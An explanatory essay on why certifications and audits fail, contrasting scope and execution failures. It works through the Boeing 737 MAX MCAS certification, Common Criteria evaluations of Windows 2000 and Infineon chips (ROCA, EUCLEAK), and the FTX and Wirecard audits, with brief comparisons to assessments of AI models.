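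The rating was Hazardous for conditions outside normal flight, which airliners seldom enter, so the limit was 1 in 10 million. Boeing's analysis assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions. Since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷, MCAS could then fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit. JATR thought the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant to help engineers choose flight tests, not for this calculation. Without that figure, MCAS would have had to be a thousand times more reliable.

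### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speed, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. The high-speed limit rose to 0.65 degrees.

Raising the MCAS limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees made the assumption about reaction time much more important. At 0.27 degrees a second, the original version would reach its limit in just over two seconds, so in a single activation a pilot who took ten seconds to react would face the same 0.6 degrees as one who took four. The new version would take more than nine seconds to reach its limit, so a pilot who took four seconds would face 1.1 degrees and one who took ten would face 2.5.

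Boeing reconsidered the rating but left it at Major, reasoning that the stabiliser has more effect at high speed, where the limit had hardly changed. According to KNKT, Boeing said that pilots had tried the full low-speed command in the simulator and rated it only Minor. That is hard to reconcile with AirlineRatings' report that the investigators found Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator. Boeing's reasoning may hold for one brief command, but an aircraft gains speed if MCAS keeps pushing it into a dive.

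Boeing did not update the rest of the safety work to reflect the change. JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C of its requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider speed range many times and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests, but JATR found that the certification plans did not mention the wider range. On the day Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

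Boeing also decided that several false activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would restore the trim after each. On the Lion Air flight, the captain did this and held his altitude. He then handed control to the first officer, who did not trim enough, and the force on his control column reached 103 pounds. The regulations allow at most 75 pounds in certification tests, for a short time and with both hands.

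### Why one sensor was enough

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one on each flight. The Major rating made this acceptable. AirInsight quotes KNKT's finding that the rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously, and the House committee adds that the rating was too low to require a second sensor. A Catastrophic rating would have ruled the design out, because under FAA guidance no single failure should lead to a catastrophe. Once Boeing had decided that pilots would respond in time, an engineer could apply every later rule correctly and still approve a design that relied on one sensor.

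Boeing's analysis of combined failures covered the case in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. Boeing had already rated that case Catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. This reasoning overlooks the possibility that MCAS made a much more likely failure, a single false reading, catastrophic too. Suppose each sensor independently gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours. Both would do so in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, well within the limit of once in a billion hours for a catastrophe. If a single false reading can now destroy the aircraft, the relevant chance is 1 in 100,000 per hour, which is 10,000 times the limit.

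Some Boeing engineers saw the problem. In December 2015, one asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the sensor's reading was faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a review meeting that month decided that other systems would react to such a failure and that there was "no need to redesign".

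An earlier version of MCAS, on the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS on the MAX as novel, partly because the tanker already had it. In its review of the redesigned MAX, the FAA (2022) listed the original MAX's use of a single sensor, MCAS's repeated commands and the extent of its authority as separate safety issues.

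### Checking code against its requirements

Aviation has a separate standard for software, DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. System engineers give the software team its requirements and a level from A to E, based on the hazard class. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Level C is for software whose failure would be Major. The team breaks the requirements into more detailed ones, writes the code, and checks each stage against the one before. Testers derive their tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. The tests must run every statement at Level C, and at Level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can independently change the decision's outcome.

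These software checks can show that the code does what the requirements say, but not that the requirements are safe, because they come from outside the software process. If a requirement says that the stabiliser must move by up to 2.5 degrees whenever one sensor reads high, code that does so is correct. A hazard class that is set too low also goes unnoticed, and it reduces the amount of checking.

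The House committee says that the unrecoverable dives violated Boeing's own design requirements for MCAS. But a test would have exposed the violation only if it had combined a false reading with a crew that did not respond as assumed. JATR recommended adding tests in which pilots depart from these assumptions.

The MAX also had the kind of fault that DO-178C is meant to catch. Its certified design included an AOA DISAGREE message that would appear when the two sensors gave different readings. A subcontractor's software showed the message only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. Neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed before the MAX entered service. The sensors on flight 610 differed by about 21 degrees, and no message appeared. KNKT concluded that the message's absence on the previous flight had made it harder for maintenance staff to find the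 faulty sensor.

### The dispute over causes

KNKT listed nine contributing factors. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises the report as finding that Boeing was the catalyst, but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Xtra Aerospace, a Florida repair shop, had miscalibrated the sensor, and the FAA revoked its certificate. Maintenance staff had earlier released the aircraft with a problem they knew might recur. During the flight, the first officer did not carry out the emergency steps he should have known by heart, and his training records already noted difficulty handling aircraft. The captain did not tell him how much trimming the aircraft needed.

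A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. That landing suggests that better training might have saved flight 610, but it doesn't show that the rating was right. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) compared that flight with the two crashes and found that the pilots' responses on all three differed from Boeing's assumptions. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the manuals, so the crews didn't know what was causing the problem.

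The Ethiopian crash caused a similar dispute. In their final report in December 2022, Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS and attributed the false sensor reading to an electrical fault. The NTSB replied that an impact, probably with a bird, had damaged the sensor, and that the report did not adequately cover the crew's performance. On either account, one bad sensor was enough to set off MCAS.

Under the boundary test, the MAX was mainly a scope failure. Engineers of the same ability would probably have found the danger if their assessment had followed a false sensor reading through MCAS to the many warnings in the cockpit, since some of the engineers involved were already asking the right questions. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA office reviewed the certification of MCAS. Its draft report identified gaps in the information Boeing had provided but no "noncompliances". Boeing also had execution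 failures. Its instructions required engineers to try to design out a hazard before relying on pilots to deal with it, but they did not do this for MCAS, and Boeing did not update its safety documents after the redesign.

### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can act on the aircraft's critical functions without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The FAA may not delegate the review of a system safety assessment until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. The agency must also approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. The act directed the FAA to work towards a changed product rule under which reviewers consider each change as part of the whole aircraft. JATR had recommended this, and had advised doing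 it jointly with other countries' authorities because they share a common approach.

The FAA has carried out parts of the act through new rules. In April 2024 it required aircraft manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are formal processes for finding and controlling hazards. In August 2024 it revised its rule on system safety assessments, more than 20 years after an advisory group proposed changes. An expert panel set up by the act reported in February 2024 that there was still a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff on safety culture.

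The act barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, so Congress exempted them that month, on condition that Boeing add safety features across the MAX fleet.

In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new MAXs, a task the agency had taken over in 2019. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches its approved design and is fit to fly. In the two aircraft that crashed, MCAS relied on a single sensor, as their approved design specified.

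## Security certificates for Windows and for Infineon chips

Aviation law determines much of what a regulator reviews in a new aircraft, although Boeing influenced how the rules applied to the 737 MAX. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for checking the security of computer products, the maker writes the scope of its own evaluation. The scheme publishes most of that scope, so when a flaw is found, outsiders can often check whether it was in scope.

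### How the Common Criteria work

The maker first writes a *security target*, which names the product, the security functions the maker claims for it and the assumptions about where and how people will use it. The *target of evaluation* is the exact set of hardware, software and guidance documents that the certificate covers. The maker then pays a licensed laboratory to test the claims, and a government body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

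A maker can also claim that its product meets a *protection profile*, a standard set of requirements for one type of product, such as operating systems. Two products that meet the same profile are easier to compare, because their makers did not each choose their own requirements. But profiles are optional and take a lot of work to write. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, thought they were less widely used than their sponsors had expected.

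The *evaluation assurance level* (EAL), from 1 to 7, describes how thoroughly the laboratory checked the product. In the version of the standard that applied in 2012, evaluators see source code or chip designs only from level 4 up, and the maker must supply a formal model of its security policy from level 6 up. The search for vulnerabilities also becomes more demanding as the level rises. A higher level can mean that evaluators look at more of the product, but it doesn't add threats to the list the product must resist.

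Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, illustrated this with a program that paints the screen red. A laboratory could certify at level 4 that the program does so very reliably, but the program would still be useless to a customer who needs a black screen. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, he concluded that a level given without its requirements "tells you absolutely nothing useful".

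### Windows 2000

In October 2002 Windows 2000 received a certificate at EAL4, with an extra requirement that Microsoft have a system for fixing flaws. Microsoft said this was the highest level any operating system had achieved, and with the broadest set of real-world scenarios. The certificate covered three editions of Windows 2000, each with Service Pack 3 and one further patch, on listed types of hardware, according to the *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) from NIAP, the US government body that ran the scheme.

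Windows 2000 met the US National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which the agency based on a class of requirements from 1985. The profile is for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against accidental or casual attempts to get round security. It is not meant to protect against determined attacks by hostile, well-funded opponents. It lists no threats, and it assumes that administrators are neither careless nor hostile, that users cooperate, and that every other system the computer communicates with is under the same management.

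A computer on the internet constantly communicates with machines that other people manage, which violates the last assumption. Shapiro said the profile amounted to advice not to connect the computer to the internet, run email or install software from anyone the owner doesn't fully trust. The certificate therefore gave almost no information about how well Windows 2000 would resist the attackers most buyers had reason to fear.

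The profile required only EAL3. Microsoft went to EAL4, which meant a more thorough check against the same profile. Shapiro saw little point in this, because greater confidence that a product meets weak requirements doesn't make the requirements stronger. In an email discussion, *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) also objected to the profile's claim to suit a "moderate" level of risk. He attributed the word to a kind of grade inflation among specialists who feared that high assurance would look impossibly difficult.

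Shapiro overstated some of his criticism. The standard required EAL4 evaluators to look at a sample of the source code, although he wrote that they need not examine the software at all. The Windows evaluators also ran Microsoft's automated tests on five configurations and added tests of their own. NIAP's report describes users as somewhat less trustworthy than the profile does, since they may try to exceed their permissions. Shapiro, who was developing a rival research system, conceded that no more complete profile for operating systems existed and that the requirements for commercial Unix systems were no better.

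NIAP also recorded a dispute about the system boundary. The profile required a product to test that the machine underneath it was working correctly. Microsoft and its laboratory replied that the hardware was part of the target of evaluation, so there was no machine underneath it. After considerable discussion, NIAP agreed and treated the requirement as satisfied. The wider boundary removed a test because the requirement applied only to what lay outside the boundary.

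Windows NT 3.5 had earlier passed a still narrower evaluation under the older US criteria, as a stand-alone machine without networking. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Microsoft Windows Receives EAL 4+ Certification* (2005) recalls a Microsoft compliance-checking tool that passed a computer only if it had no network connection and no floppy drive. The comment is weak evidence about the tool, but it describes the same exclusion of networking.

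Nobody has shown that the Windows 2000 evaluators did poor work. The certificate misled people who took "certified at EAL4" to mean "safe to connect", and the verdict would probably have been different if the profile had included hostile outsiders. The failure was therefore one of scope, though any buyer could have discovered it by reading the profile's first few pages.

### ROCA: keys from a certified library

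In October 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a weakness in how a software library from the German chipmaker Infineon generated keys for RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA key has a public half and a secret half, and it is secure only if nobody can work out the secret half from the public one. ROCA allowed attackers to do this for keys generated by the library. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* gave the average time needed for a 2,048-bit key as about 50 years on one processor, or a month on 600.

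*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec et al., 2017) estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. These devices included about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, which Estonians use to sign documents and vote online. According to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), Estonia blocked the cards on 3 November and began to replace their certificates, and officials had found no sign of identity theft.

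The flawed library was part of a target of evaluation. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which shares the initials BSI with the British standards body, certified an Infineon chip called the M7892 B11 at EAL6+ in September 2012. The certification report, BSI (2012), lists version 1.02.013 of the RSA library as covered. NVD's *CVE-2017-15361* (2017), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, identifies that version as flawed. The office recertified the chip with that library in 2015 (BSI, 2015) and again in September 2017, about six weeks before the flaw was publicly disclosed.

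It is less clear what the evaluators were supposed to check. The 2012 report lists key generation as a function of the elliptic-curve library, a separate part of the software, but not of the RSA library. It also states that the strength of the cryptographic algorithms "was not rated", citing a provision of German law. On that basis, an evaluator could confirm that the RSA functions ran as specified and resisted tampering without checking whether the keys were hard to break. But Infineon says the office certified the key-generation function as part of the library, and that nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification.

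*ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), a blog post from the security company RSA, defended the certification scheme by arguing that an evaluation excludes anything the target of evaluation does not mention, however closely related. The writer was unsure whether the certificate under discussion covered an affected chip. For the M7892, this defence only partly works, because the target of evaluation did name the library.

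The public record therefore shows that the flawed library was inside the evaluation boundary, but not whether the evaluation included the strength of the library's keys. If the evaluators had to judge that strength, they missed the flaw. If the exclusion covered it, the main fault was in the scope, because the exclusion removed the question from the evaluation rather than setting a low standard for it. The full security target and the laboratory's technical report would probably show which of these happened, but both are confidential.

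Two pieces of evidence suggest that the question would have been reasonable to ask. *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards* describes an earlier case in which researchers recovered secret keys made by smart cards with a Renesas chip that the German office had certified at EAL4+. And when the office renewed the M7892 certificate in January 2018, after ROCA, it did rate the strength of RSA key generation, but only for a new version of the library (BSI, 2018).

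It is harder to say whether a good evaluator would have found ROCA in 2012. Nemec and colleagues could recognise a weak key in microseconds on a laptop, but only once they knew what to look for. Infineon had used the key-generation method since about 2010, after reviews that it describes as thorough.

### EUCLEAK: a leak that evaluators missed

The second flaw was in the elliptic-curve part of Infineon's software library. In September 2024, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that someone with a few minutes of physical access to a device could extract the secret key it used for digital signatures by measuring the chip's electromagnetic signals. Thomas Roche, of the French security laboratory NinjaLab, demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to websites, and concluded that every Infineon security chip running the library was vulnerable. The attack needs expensive equipment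 and considerable skill, and he advised people to keep using their YubiKeys because logging in without one is riskier.

Roche estimated that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. The Infineon certificates are much clearer about what the evaluations covered. The 2012 report includes the elliptic-curve library in the target of evaluation and lists signature generation as one of its functions. According to the report, the product has countermeasures against attacks that measure a chip's power consumption and protects keys from leaking during elliptic-curve operations, and penetration tests confirmed resistance to attackers with "high attack potential".

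Roche exploited the way Infineon had programmed the signature method, not a weakness in its mathematics, so the report's exclusion of algorithm strength does not justify the verdict. The exclusion also mentions implementations, but only those for encryption and decryption, and the flaw was in signatures. On the most natural reading, the signature function and this general type of attack were both in scope, and the evaluators missed the flaw.

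The evaluators missed the flaw, but without the confidential technical reports an outsider cannot establish that they were careless. Roche believed that nobody had previously shown this calculation to be vulnerable in this way, so some laboratories may have done everything that specialists then knew how to do. The office certifies resistance at the date of the certificate and warns that attack methods change. But evaluators already knew to look for leaks of this general kind, and they had many opportunities to do so.

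The 80 evaluations of the library were not independent, which made it more likely that all of them would miss the flaw. If each had an independent 5% chance of finding it, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be 0.95⁸⁰, or under 2%. But the 2018 and 2024 renewals of the M7892 certificate each reused results from the previous evaluation, and the same laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, carried out the evaluations in 2012, 2018 and 2024. A mistaken conclusion in an early evaluation could therefore pass into later ones without anyone re-examining the code.

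### The same level with a smaller scope

The history of the M7892 certificate also shows that readers can infer little about coverage from the level. The office renewed the certificate on 7 November 2024, two months after Roche's disclosure. BSI (2024) says that the renewal focused on updated user guidance and "scope reduction".

| Year of certificate | Level | RSA key generation | Elliptic-curve signatures |
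|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | EAL6+ | Library covered, key generation not named in the public report | Covered |
| 2018 | EAL6+ | Strength rated for the new library only | Old and new libraries covered |
| 2024 | EAL6+ | Covered only with the newest library | Not covered with the oldest library |

A buyer who compared only the levels would have seen no change in twelve years. In 2018 the oldest library, which had the ROCA flaw, was still an option on a chip with an EAL6+ certificate. Customer guidance may have warned against generating keys with it. In 2024 the certificate still listed the same library but no longer covered its signatures. The timing suggests a connection to EUCLEAK, but the 2024 report doesn't mention it. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that some products certified by the German office apparently had the flaw and needed updated software to be recertified.

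### The defence of the scheme and its European successor

In a talk on ROCA, Ansper (2017), Arne Ansper titled one slide "Certified is not Secure" and explained that a certificate does not promise security against all known and unknown threats. The scheme's defenders say the same, and they can point out that this limit is written in the documents. Each German certificate states that it is not an endorsement of the product. The 2024 conditions also require Infineon to refer to the certification report when it advertises the certificate, and to tell the office about new vulnerabilities.

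The scheme's strength is that its scopes are public and specific. The 2012 report gives the version of each library, the RSA key lengths it covers and the city where Infineon makes the chip, and it includes instructions for customers to check that a library file is the certified one. The website behind sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* shows certificates side by side and matches them to products with known vulnerabilities. It links the September 2017 certificate to the flawed RSA library. Few assessments of AI models identify the model version, settings and assumed environment precisely enough to be compared and matched in this way. A grade such as the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would not supply those details by itself.

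Publishing the documents is only a limited defence. Estonian cardholders could hardly have been expected to read a 44-page report on a chip, and those who did would not have learned whether anyone had checked the strength of the keys. Publication helps most when a specialist reads the documents for the public, as Shapiro did for Windows.

In the European Union, a common scheme, the EUCC, is replacing national ones such as Germany's. The European Commission adopted it in January 2024, and it has applied since 27 February 2025. Certifications already under way in national schemes had until 27 February 2026 to finish, and certificates from those schemes remain valid until they expire. The EUCC is voluntary unless another law requires a certificate. It has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how demanding the evaluators' search for vulnerabilities was. It keeps the Common Criteria's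 security targets and protection profiles, so a buyer in 2026 still has to read the security target to find out what the evaluators searched.

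## The audits of FTX and Wirecard

The maker of a security chip can write the scope of its own evaluation. A company has less control over its financial audit, because law and professional standards require an opinion on the accounts as a whole. But its owners decide which businesses share a set of accounts, and its auditor decides how closely to examine each part. The German payments company Wirecard, which collapsed in June 2020, and the crypto exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, both had audited accounts. Much of the danger at FTX was in a trading firm that neither of its auditors covered. Wirecard's audited accounts did include the missing money, but the auditors had accepted weak evidence that it existed.

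### How auditors decide where to look

Auditors start by setting materiality, the size above which an error matters to readers. A common starting point is 5% of yearly profit before tax, or €10 million for a group with a profit of €200 million. The figure helps determine how much the auditor tests and which errors the company must correct. A smaller error can still be material if it hides a crime or turns a loss into a profit.

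Suppose this group has ten subsidiaries and a different auditor checks each one against the €10 million limit. Each subsidiary has overstated its profit by €8 million, so all ten pass. Together they have overstated the group's profit by €80 million, and its true profit is €120 million. An assessor who checks a company's AI models one at a time can miss a total in the same way.

ISA 600, the international standard for group audits, deals with this by requiring a lower limit for each component, such as a subsidiary, than for the group. If the limit were €1 million each, the ten subsidiaries could not hide more than €10 million in total without at least one of them exceeding it. But the standard allows the component limits to add up to more than the group's, because honest mistakes partly cancel out. If each subsidiary had an independent error of €3 million, equally likely to be too high or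 too low, the typical total would be √10 × €3 million, or about €9.5 million. If a manager were inflating profits, the errors would all be in the same direction and add up to €30 million. Component auditors must also report the smaller errors they find, unless these are trivial, so that the group auditor can add them up, but this doesn't help with errors that nobody has found.

The group auditor also chooses which subsidiaries get a full audit. Under the version of ISA 600 in force during the Wirecard audits, these were mainly the "significant" components, and the guidance suggested 15% of a measure such as assets or profit as a possible threshold. For the smallest subsidiaries, the auditor could just analyse their figures at group level. A revised version, for financial years starting on or after 15 December 2023, drops the "significant" category. The group auditor now starts with the ways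 the group's accounts could be wrong and works out where to look for each.

Companies listed in the US must report each year on whether their internal controls over accounting work. When a company buys another business, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let managers leave it out of that report entirely for up to a year, provided they disclose the omission and the size of the business. The auditor may also leave it out of the audit of controls, though its figures still go into the audited accounts. The exemption is reasonable because new owners need time to examine an unfamiliar accounting system, but it applies when they know the business least.

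### FTX and the trading firm next door

When FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, John Ray, a restructuring specialist who had worked on the aftermath of Enron, replaced its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as chief executive. *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (Ray, 2022) sorted the companies that Bankman-Fried controlled into four groups.

| Group | Auditor for 2021 | Assets on its books, September 2022 |
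|---|---|---|
| US exchange and related businesses | Armanino | $1.4 billion |
| International exchange, FTX.com | Prager Metis | $2.3 billion |
| Alameda, a crypto hedge fund | None that Ray could find | $13.5 billion |
| Venture investments | None that Ray could find | $2.0 billion |

Ray had no confidence in any of these balance sheets, which Bankman-Fried's staff had prepared. But they showed Alameda with more than three times the assets of the two audited groups combined. Alameda's recorded assets included $4.1 billion in loans to related parties, of which $1 billion had gone to Bankman-Fried.

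Group accounts normally combine a parent company with the companies it controls. The common owner of Alameda and the two exchanges was a person, so no parent company had to prepare accounts covering them all. Alameda also fell outside the rules for group audits because it was not a subsidiary of either exchange.

FTX customers' money went to Alameda. At Bankman-Fried's trial in 2023, his co-founder Gary Wang testified that FTX's software let Alameda withdraw more than it had deposited, which meant drawing on other customers' money. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

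The exchanges' own accounts were also incomplete. According to Ray, their balance sheets recorded neither the crypto that customers had deposited nor the exchanges' duty to return it. An exchange that owed its customers coins worth $10 billion but held only $2 billion of them would therefore show the same balance sheet as one that held all $10 billion. Bankman-Fried claimed that about $15 billion of assets were on FTX.com at the end of 2021. In September 2022, its balance sheet showed total liabilities of less than $500 million.

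Bankman-Fried used the audits to reassure people. On 7 November 2022, four days before the bankruptcy, he wrote on Twitter that FTX had audited accounts and more than $1 billion in excess cash. The audits covered the exchanges up to the end of 2021, but not Alameda. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that it used billions of dollars of customers' money to repay its lenders in June 2022, after the audited year.

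The boundary does not fully excuse the auditors. In September 2024 the SEC (2024) settled a case against Prager Metis over two audit reports on FTX. It alleged that the firm had falsely stated that its audits met professional standards, and had not properly assessed whether it had the skills and staff for the work. According to the SEC, the most significant failure was not understanding the extra risk created by FTX's relationship with Alameda. Accounting Today's *Prager Metis to pay $1.95M for FTX audits, independence violations* quotes the charge that the team "collectively lacked the competence, experience and knowledge" for the audits. Auditor Liability Bulletin's *SEC Enters Proposed Consent Judgments with Prager Metis to Resolve Separate Actions* (2024) notes that the SEC also alleged that FTX provided the reports in connection with a sale of its shares. Prager Metis agreed to a $745,000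 penalty for the FTX audits without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided whether they were true.

The boundary test gives a mixed result for FTX. A competent auditor responsible for both Alameda and the exchange would have had to compare what Alameda had taken with what the exchange owed its customers, and would probably have found any shortfall that existed at the time. A team as weak as the SEC alleges FTX's was might have missed it wherever the audit's boundary was drawn. Auditing standards require auditors to examine a client's dealings with related parties, which include companies under the same control, so a competent auditor of FTX.com alone should still have asked what Alameda could do with customers' money.

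### Wirecard's money in trust

Wirecard processed card payments for merchants. It was worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018 and belonged to Germany's main share index. In some markets, Wirecard referred customers to outside partners, which processed their payments. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that three of these partners had accounted for half of Wirecard's revenue in 2016 and nearly all its profit. It also questioned whether some of the customers existed.

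The partners supposedly owed Wirecard the processing fees, less their own commission. Most of this money supposedly went into a trustee's accounts rather than Wirecard's own, as security in case merchants' customers demanded refunds. Wirecard counted these balances as cash. The evidence for them was a quarterly letter from the trustee that gave a single total and no individual payments. Wirecard's accountants adjusted their books to match each new total, so agreement between the books and the letter proved very little.

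One of the units that booked this business was in Ireland, where a small local firm audited it. The Irish audit regulator, IAASA, describes that firm's work in its *Public Notice* (2023). In 2017 about 70% of the unit's revenue came through one partner, Al Alam. The auditor tested 15 sales, worth 1.1% of the total, and none of them involved Al Alam. The trustee's letter for the end of that year showed €34 million more than the company's books, but the auditor had no bank statements on file that could explain the difference.

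The auditor noticed that something was wrong. In a letter on his findings, he wrote that about €94 million of sales had gone through Al Alam that year but only €14 million had arrived, while €150 million had moved from Al Alam into the trustee account. He warned that the unit could lose the whole balance of €327 million. By the figures in his letter, the balance had risen by exactly €150 million, so no interest, fee or refund had changed it. He still signed an opinion without reservations. IAASA found that he had raised issues with local managers and with EY, which audited the group, but had not taken the risk of loss into account when he judged whether the company could recover the money. He admitted the breaches, and IAASA reprimanded him and fined him €19,500.

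### What KPMG could not confirm

In October 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board hired another large accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate the allegations. KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020) appeared the following April. To trace payments from the original card transactions to the bank, KPMG asked for transaction data, the partners' contracts with merchants and statements for the trustee accounts. It received none of these for 2016 to 2018. The trustee had ended its relationship with Wirecard in late 2019 and no longer answered requests.

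KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the partner revenues for those years existed. It could verify €85 million that the partners had paid into accounts at Wirecard's own bank. For the around €1 billion that they had supposedly paid into the trustee accounts, about 92% of the total, its only evidence was the trustee's letters.

A new trustee said it had moved the money to two other banks, but the statements it supplied did not mention Wirecard. KPMG visited the banks in March 2020, and an employee at one branch said the bank was holding the money for Wirecard. EY then passed on scanned letters from both banks that also named Wirecard companies as the owners of the money. KPMG wanted the departments that normally handle such requests to send it letters directly. The pandemic delayed those letters, and KPMG declined to treat the scans as reliable in the meantime.

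In one test, KPMG compared more than 200 million transaction records that Wirecard gave it for December 2019 with the partners' own statements, and the totals differed by at most 0.017%. KPMG called this an interim result and drew no conclusions from it about other periods. The test compared one set of records with another, so it would have given the same result if someone had invented both. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reports that in September 2026 the presiding judge in the trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, said the court had found no sign that the partner business had existed. Braun maintains that it was real and that others stole the proceeds. dpa-AFX's *Wirecard* (2026) reports that the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027.

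KPMG devoted several pages of its report to the limits of its work. It said that it could not verify that the documents were authentic and was giving no opinion on the annual accounts. Within hours of receiving the report, Wirecard (2020) announced that KPMG had found no "incriminating evidence" of balance sheet forgery. The announcement was literally true, but it made it sound as if KPMG had cleared the company, when KPMG had been unable to check. Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), published five days later, went further and described the partner revenues as verified "in the sense of an audit of annual accounts".

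EY did not sign Wirecard's 2019 accounts. In June 2020 the two Philippine banks said that documents in their names were false. According to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, Wirecard announced on 22 June that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in trustee accounts was missing. It filed for insolvency three days later.

### Was Wirecard a scope failure?

KPMG found that EY had classed Wirecard's Irish and Dubai units as "full scope" in its group audits for 2016 to 2018, although the Financial Times had reported that neither EY nor its partner firms audited those units. The accounts on which EY gave its opinion included the trustee balances, and auditing standards already required sufficient evidence for them. The "full scope" label identified the units EY was covering but did not indicate the quality of its evidence.

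An auditor who could have asked for evidence and didn't has done poor work within the audit's boundary, and that choice does not count as a boundary itself. KPMG asked for bank statements, did not get them, and reported that its work was limited by lack of access. EY, however, did not ask the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money for crucial account information for several years, according to The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY’s Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024). A review for the German parliament found that EY had missed signs of fraud and relied on executives' verbal assurances. Wirecard was therefore mainly an execution failure, which the people behind the fraud exploited.

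Forged documents are hard to detect, as EY's defenders can fairly point out. Given the false letters attributed to the Philippine banks, a request for "bank confirmation" might have produced another forgery. The auditor has to get the reply directly from the bank, using contact details that the client did not supply. The judge in Braun's trial thought EY could have acted differently and brought the affair to light more than a year earlier.

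In 2023 Germany's audit regulator, APAS, fined EY €500,000 over the audits for 2016 to 2018 and barred it for two years from taking on new clients "of public interest", as The Independent reported. People familiar with the investigation told the Financial Times that APAS had found the audits at least negligent, and grossly negligent in part, but had not established criminal intent. If there was no intent, German law would cap EY's liability in a civil case at €4 million. EY disagreed with some of the findings but dropped its appeal in 2024. Wirecard's insolvency administrator is seeking €1.5 billion and has won a case in Germany's Federal Court of Justice for access to EY's files, according to Heise's *Wirecard scandal*. Some researchers have proposed a regulator like APAS for AI audits.

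### The expectation gap

A clean audit opinion offers "reasonable assurance", a high degree of confidence but not a guarantee, that a company's accounts contain no material errors. Many people take it to mean that someone has checked that the company is honest and sound. Accountants have called this difference the expectation gap since the 1970s. It is the financial version of the difference between a scoped claim and a headline claim.

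In a study published in 1993, the accounting researcher Brenda Porter measured the gap in New Zealand. She attributed about half of it to duties that the public could reasonably expect but that the standards did not impose. About a third came from unreasonable expectations, and the remaining sixth from auditors who fell short of the existing standards. Only that sixth is a problem of execution, so more careful auditors would not reduce the half that comes from the scope of the standards.

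Auditors reply that they state the limits of their work in their reports. The standard wording is that managers are responsible for preparing the accounts, and that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error because fraud may involve forgery and collusion. Since 2016 auditors of listed companies have also had to describe the matters that needed most attention, and in the UK they must disclose their materiality figure and explain their scope. An audit designed to catch every forgery would cost far more and would require auditors to treat honest managers as suspects.

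Critics answer that readers learn nothing about a particular company from a warning repeated in almost identical words in every report. They also note that the limits excuse less than the profession suggests, because auditors must seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. In a 2019 review for the UK government, Donald Brydon recommended stating plainly that auditors have a duty to try to detect material fraud. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026, a revised international standard requires auditors of listed companies to say more about fraud in their reports. The critics have the stronger argument over Wirecard, because it is normal to expect an auditor to establish that €1.9 billion in cash exists.

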